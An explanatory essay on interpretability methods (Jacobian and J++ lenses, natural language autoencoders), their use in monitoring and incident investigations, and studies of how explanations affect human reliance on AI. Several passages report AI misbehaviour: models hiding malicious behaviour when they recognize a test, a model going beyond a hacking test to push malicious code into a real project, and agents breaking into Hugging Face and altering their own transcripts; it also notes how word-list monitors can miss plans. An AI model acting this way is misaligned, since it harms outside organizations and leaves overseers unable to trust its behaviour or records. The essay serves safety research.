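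The averaging matters most. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* uses the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has, which a Qwen model answers correctly without writing any reasoning. A person would think of a spider first. Suppose the model does too, and that pushing its activations a little in the "spider" direction changes two scores as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Change in "spider" | Change in "eight" |
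|---|---|---|
| The question about legs | +1 | +4 |
| Name the animal in this photo | +3 | 0 |
| A children's story | +2 | 0 |
| Advice on pests | +2 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +1 |

If we look only at the first prompt, the direction seems to mean "eight", because that is what the model uses it for there. On average across prompts, it means "spider", which is the step we want to see.

Readings often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness" as it did so. In safety tests, "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared during strategic deliberation that the model didn't write out. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code.

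### Checking the readings

A word in the readout could be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measure how strongly an activation points in the directions of two words, then swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. If the Qwen model uses "spider" to count legs, swapping "spider" for "ant" should change its answer from eight to six.

The most relevant result for safety is about models that recognize they are being tested. The lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during evaluations, and removing the directions for these words could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This is better evidence than the words alone, since it suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognized the test.

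In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted. The lens then showed words such as "honest" and "integrity", and removing them undid most of the improvement.

However, the lens misses much of a model's processing and most of its features. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part of the computation that the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, though it did poorly on more complex reasoning that it didn't write out. The basic version of the lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to name. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly show the next word.

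People outside Anthropic have tested the lens on open models, with mixed results. Anthropic published a set of commentaries on the paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). In them, Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a small network adds modulo 113, reports independently replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the older logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested. Increasing the text used from 30 sequences to 150 made almost no difference, and the correct answer still ranked around 11,000th in the first layer and 405th in the ninth.

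GPT-2 is tiny compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 150 sequences are far fewer than a thousand, so I would treat this as weak evidence about large models. The safer conclusion is that anyone who wants to use the lens on a new model has to test it there first.

An improved version followed in October. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in the text give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil an average that weights all positions equally. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian J_c for each one, and combines them with learned weights:

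J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃ + …

For instance, suppose three clusters of equal size put the effect of a direction on "spider" at 2, 3 and −11. The plain average is −2, so "spider" would drop down the list. With learned weights of ½, ½ and 0, the combined effect is 2.5. In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters like the third. The J++ lens also traces effects back through the layers using a different rule, taken from a variant called the R-lens. At the end, it filters out spurious words. In the researchers' own tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, but they ask readers to treat this as an informal lab update.

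Even a perfect lens wouldn't show how the model got to a concept. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the J-lens as a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens that takes little compute, but says it finds a model's variables and not its algorithm. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, a lens might have shown that it had reached 95 before it wrote the number, but wouldn't have shown the separate paths for the rough size and the last digit.

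### Turning activations into sentences

Some methods describe activations in sentences, which can express much more than a list of words. In December 2025, Anthropic described "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published natural language autoencoders in May 2026, which describe activations without needing a question.

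Such an autoencoder consists of two copies of the model. The first turns an activation h into a written description. The second tries to recover the activation from the description alone, producing ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to bring ĥ close to h. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the method relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly check a description of it.

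A common way to score the result is:

score = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 10, and the reconstruction has an error of 3, the score is 0.7.

A description can pass this check without being true. If the two copies came to use "the user is asking about bananas" as a code for "this is a test", the second copy would recover the activation perfectly from a sentence that misleads every human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards readable or faithful descriptions. They nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, for example about a user's occupation.

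An outside test shows that the danger is real. The training starts from examples in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed those guesses for autoencoders built on Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoders were somewhat robust to irrelevant statements in the guesses. But when training started from entirely implausible statements, the finished autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3 percent of what it wrote was implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true, much as a low reconstruction error was for sparse autoencoders.

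The starting examples also influence the style of the descriptions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like, and that a penalty during training kept the descriptions close to that style. So we can learn little about the model from the fact that a description reads like an inner monologue.

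Dubach also reports that the descriptions mentioned being tested in 26 percent of transcripts from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, and in under 1 percent of real conversations on Claude's website. One would expect a difference in this direction if the tool detects something real. However, the copy that writes the descriptions is also a capable language model. If an activation contains enough information about a benchmark problem, the copy might infer that this is a test, even if the original model never did.

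For this reason the researchers confirm important readings with other methods, such as using other interpretability tools or changing the prompt. If a description suggests that a model is behaving well because it recognizes a test, they can make the situation look more or less like a test and see whether the behaviour changes.

### What monitoring involves

A monitor in production has to use little compute, because it may run on every token. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring with the lens adds almost no compute to generating text if it tracks only a small set of words. As a rough calculation, a model with 32 billion weights needs about 32 billion multiplications to generate one token. If its residual stream has 5,120 numbers, checking 100 words at one layer takes 100 × 5,120 multiplications, or about half a million.

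Someone has to choose the monitor's words in advance, so a monitor that checks for "secretly" and "trick" could miss a harmful plan that the model represents in other terms. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a word list, but it has to run a whole copy of the model to write each description. If a description is 100 tokens long, describing one activation takes about as much computing as writing 100 tokens of ordinary text. It would make sense to run the monitor, which needs less computing, on everything and use the autoencoder on whatever looks suspicious.

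False alarms are a bigger problem at this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's tests and training, for cases where a model reached real systems without permission. A first scan of the text flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. A monitor that raised one false alarm per 1,000 transcripts would have flagged about 481,000 to find those four.

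These figures come from reading text, not activations. Without Claude's weights, outsiders have a much harder time establishing how often Anthropic's internal monitors catch a problem or raise a false alarm. Outsiders can test similar tools on open models, but those models may behave differently.

### Finding out why a model misbehaved

Investigators have more time than a monitor does, and they can check what a reading suggests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages for no apparent reason. Anthropic reports that natural language autoencoders helped its researchers find the training data responsible. Once they had found the data, the explanation no longer depended on the autoencoder's description alone. But the fault was harmless and had a fairly simple cause. The same approach may work less well when the cause is a tendency that many kinds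 of training have reinforced.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst of these runs, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm, but treated the incident as serious and investigated how alignment failures had contributed to it.

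Lindsey names this among the investigations the interpretability team has invested in, and explains that they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A model that attacks a real system because it believes the system is simulated has made a different mistake from one that knows the system is real, though both can write the same commands. Claude's beliefs also mattered in Anthropic's four other incidents, because the evaluators had wrongly told it that it was in a simulation without internet access.

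In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This describes how the models went wrong, but doesn't identify the training that caused the faults.

The investigations also left open whether later models have really improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed on why newer ones behaved better. The two explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested, and good behaviour in a test fits both. A reading of "fake" in the activations would show at most that a newer model had recognized the test. To find out whether this made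 it behave well, researchers would have to remove that recognition and run the test again, and the result would cover only the situations they tried.

Without internal evidence, investigators have to rely on transcripts that agents may have altered. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) examines the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days with about 1,300 transcripts, but could not query the main model involved. Agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Activations recorded at the time would have been a useful second source.

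But reading text would also have helped a great deal. Henry quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Interest at OpenAI and Barclays

Companies besides Anthropic are interested in these methods. In 2026, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in work by Cammarata, who argues that ordinary neurons are mostly readable. The talks show that OpenAI saw some value in the research, but not that the methods work on its models.

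Banks have reason to want such tools, since they must manage the risks of the models they use. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A bank that uses a model only through another company's interface receives text but not activations, so it must either rely on the developer's monitoring or run an open model itself. The second option is becoming easier because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for popular open models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code and lenses, with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

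## How people use models they can read

So far, those looking inside models have mostly been researchers, auditors and developers. Most people who rely on a model see only its answers, and seeing how it works wouldn't necessarily help them make better decisions. The case for simple models partly assumes that it would, because people could notice when the model's reasoning is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*).

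### Guessing apartment prices

The participants estimated what apartments in one part of New York had sold for, with a model's prediction to help them. The model had either two inputs or eight, and people saw either its full formula or only its prediction. With two inputs, the formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

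The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. For each apartment, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best, while those who saw the eight-input formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

Understanding the model didn't help people decide when to follow it. On ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate on average than the people using it, so they would have done better to copy its predictions. Those who saw the two-input formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, but they strayed from its predictions about as much as those who had the eight-input black box.

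The results were surprising for two unusual apartments that the model priced far too high. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, and the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. For this apartment, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people strayed from the prediction, but people with a model made larger errors than people without one.

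### Why the formula made errors harder to notice

The formula shows where the mistake comes from, since it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the formula to look closely at the apartment. Those who understood the model had also just guessed that its prediction would be high, which may have raised their own estimates.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, the researchers didn't ask participants to guess the model's prediction, and they warned half of them about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those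 who saw the formula again corrected the model less. The warning led people to correct the model more, and among those who got it, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that showing people how a model works doesn't automatically help them catch its errors, and can make them worse at it. The harmful effect appeared in three of the four experiments. But the participants were laypeople recruited online, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms immediately. The experiments also used only one simple model and a few strange apartments.

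### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of single answers with 1,626 people. The participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the examples so that the AI was about as accurate as a person. On the beer reviews, it judged 42 of 50 correctly.

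Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or, for the logic questions, a short written argument. Without the AI's help, people judged beer reviews correctly 82 percent of the time. With its recommendation and confidence, they were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they were right 88 percent of the time, which was not a significant change.

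The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because they could easily spot most of its mistakes.

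Earlier studies had often found that explanations help. Bansal and colleagues point out that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than either the people alone or the people and AI together. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's advice would have improved their results, even if it didn't help them judge that advice.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To tell persuasion from better judgment, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. They calculate two numbers:

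relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

They leave out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because these don't show who relied on whom. Suppose someone disagrees with the AI about 20 reviews, and each of them is right about ten:

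| Explanation | Switches to the right answer | Keeps the right answer | AI reliance | Self-reliance | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 30% | 70% | 10 of 20 |
| Merely persuasive | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 10 of 20 |
| Informative | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 50% | 70% | 12 of 20 |

The persuasive explanation makes the person accept more advice without improving the result. If the AI had been right in all 20 disagreements, the same explanation would have raised the number of right answers from 6 to 10 and looked like a success.

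Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people, who had to pick out fake hotel reviews. The AI's advice was wrong half the time by design. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, which was barely statistically significant. Self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, which could easily be chance. So this explanation may have been closer to the informative kind. But people with the AI's help were not significantly more accurate than people alone, so the experiment didn't meet the researchers' own standard for appropriate reliance, that the person and the AI together must do better than either one alone.

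Other explanations are closer to the persuasive kind. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to important inputs, but they lowered self-reliance compared with no explanation.

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for these measurements. In the hotel experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, even though people's behaviour had changed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. The more successful methods for improving reliance included offering a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick, automatic judgments. Showing examples or important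 inputs generally had no effect. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so these results may not apply to doctors or judges.

### Experiments with language models

Language models can write an explanation for any answer, and people seem to respond to these explanations much as they did to highlighted words. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with the help of a model's response, which varied in whether it contained an explanation, sources or inconsistencies. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. The 2026 paper also cites a study in which people who saw one explanation at a time found unfaithful explanations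 as trustworthy as genuine ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people didn't get better at rejecting bad advice. They overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, an insignificant difference statistically.

How much people rely on an AI may depend on whether they read its explanation or check the evidence themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the evidence tended to say they relied less on the AI, while people who used its explanations tended to say they relied on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already trusted the AI may have felt less need to check.

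### Showing users a model's activations

All these explanations describe a model from the outside or come from text it generates. Very few experiments have shown ordinary users anything measured inside a language model. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write the instructions for an emotional support chatbot. About half of them saw a circular chart of traits predicted from the model's activations, such as empathy, flattery and toxicity.

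To get a direction v for a trait such as flattery, the researchers subtract the model's average activations when it is being honest from its average activations when it is flattering the user. They then measure how far a new activation a points in that direction. In the later version of the method, the score is:

score = (a · v) / |v|²

If v is (3, 4) and a is (4, 2), the score is (12 + 8) / 25 = 0.8.

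People who had the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. At the end, they reported more trust in their chatbot than people without the chart did (5.60 compared with 5.13). But they didn't revise their instructions more often, their finished chatbots had similar traits, and they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The effect on trust is uncertain, because the increase in trust over the conversation didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the effect is real, it is concerning, because people trusted the chatbot more without having made it any better.

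A second study was more encouraging. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions, talked to it and then judged how it had behaved. Some saw a fixed chart, some a chart that changed during the conversation, and some no chart. The charts improved people's judgments by 0.36 standard deviations, which would put the average person with a chart ahead of about 64 percent of people without one. The changing chart worked better than the fixed one, and the charts also reduced overconfidence.

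In the 2025 study, the researchers scored people's predictions against the same activation-based measure that the chart displayed. If they did this again in 2026, part of the improvement may only reflect people's ability to read the chart. The measure's scores closely followed the strength of a trait that the researchers had requested in the chatbot's instructions, but comparing the scores with how the chatbot later treats its users would be a stronger check.

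Neither study tested whether people could tell a right answer from a wrong one, and a trait score is much simpler than a circuit. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers showed features, circuits or neuron descriptions to people who rely on a model's answers and measured whether they accepted the right answers and rejected the wrong ones. So the claim that mechanistic explanations help users decide what to trust is still untested, and the results with simpler explanations are a reason not to assume it.

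### From an expert's evidence to a user's decision

Even if such explanations helped, most users couldn't obtain or check them, because doing so takes expert work and access to the model's activations. Users therefore have to get experts' evidence through an intermediary, such as an auditor, a regulator or an organization that publishes tests.

In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues examined the model by reading its formula. They saw how much it added for each bathroom and used this to find apartments that the model would overprice. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The participants, who used the model to estimate prices, had the same formula in front of them and still gave prices that were too high, but a short warning on those apartments helped.

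An intermediary who wanted to do this for a language model would need access to the weights and activations of the version people use. Access to an earlier version would help too, because comparing two versions has made hidden behaviours easier to find. The intermediary would need enough independence to publish unwelcome results, and would have to repeat the work when the developer changed the model. Expertise alone isn't enough, because extra information can mislead auditors too, as steering towards honesty did in *AuditBench*.

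The findings also have to become claims that someone can test and a user can act on. For example, "Haiku is more likely to invent facts about famous people than to admit it doesn't know them" would be a useful warning if it were true, and anyone could check it by asking about a thousand names. "Haiku has features for familiar names" would mean little to a user. Karny and colleagues suggest a standard "nutritional label" for chatbots, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest alerting users when a case is unusual. Before relying on either, an intermediary should measure whether it helps people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones.

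With the famous names, a user could rely on the published test without understanding or trusting the work on Haiku's features, because that work would only have suggested what to test. With hidden behaviour, users would have to rely on the auditor's method itself, because nobody knows which prompts to try.
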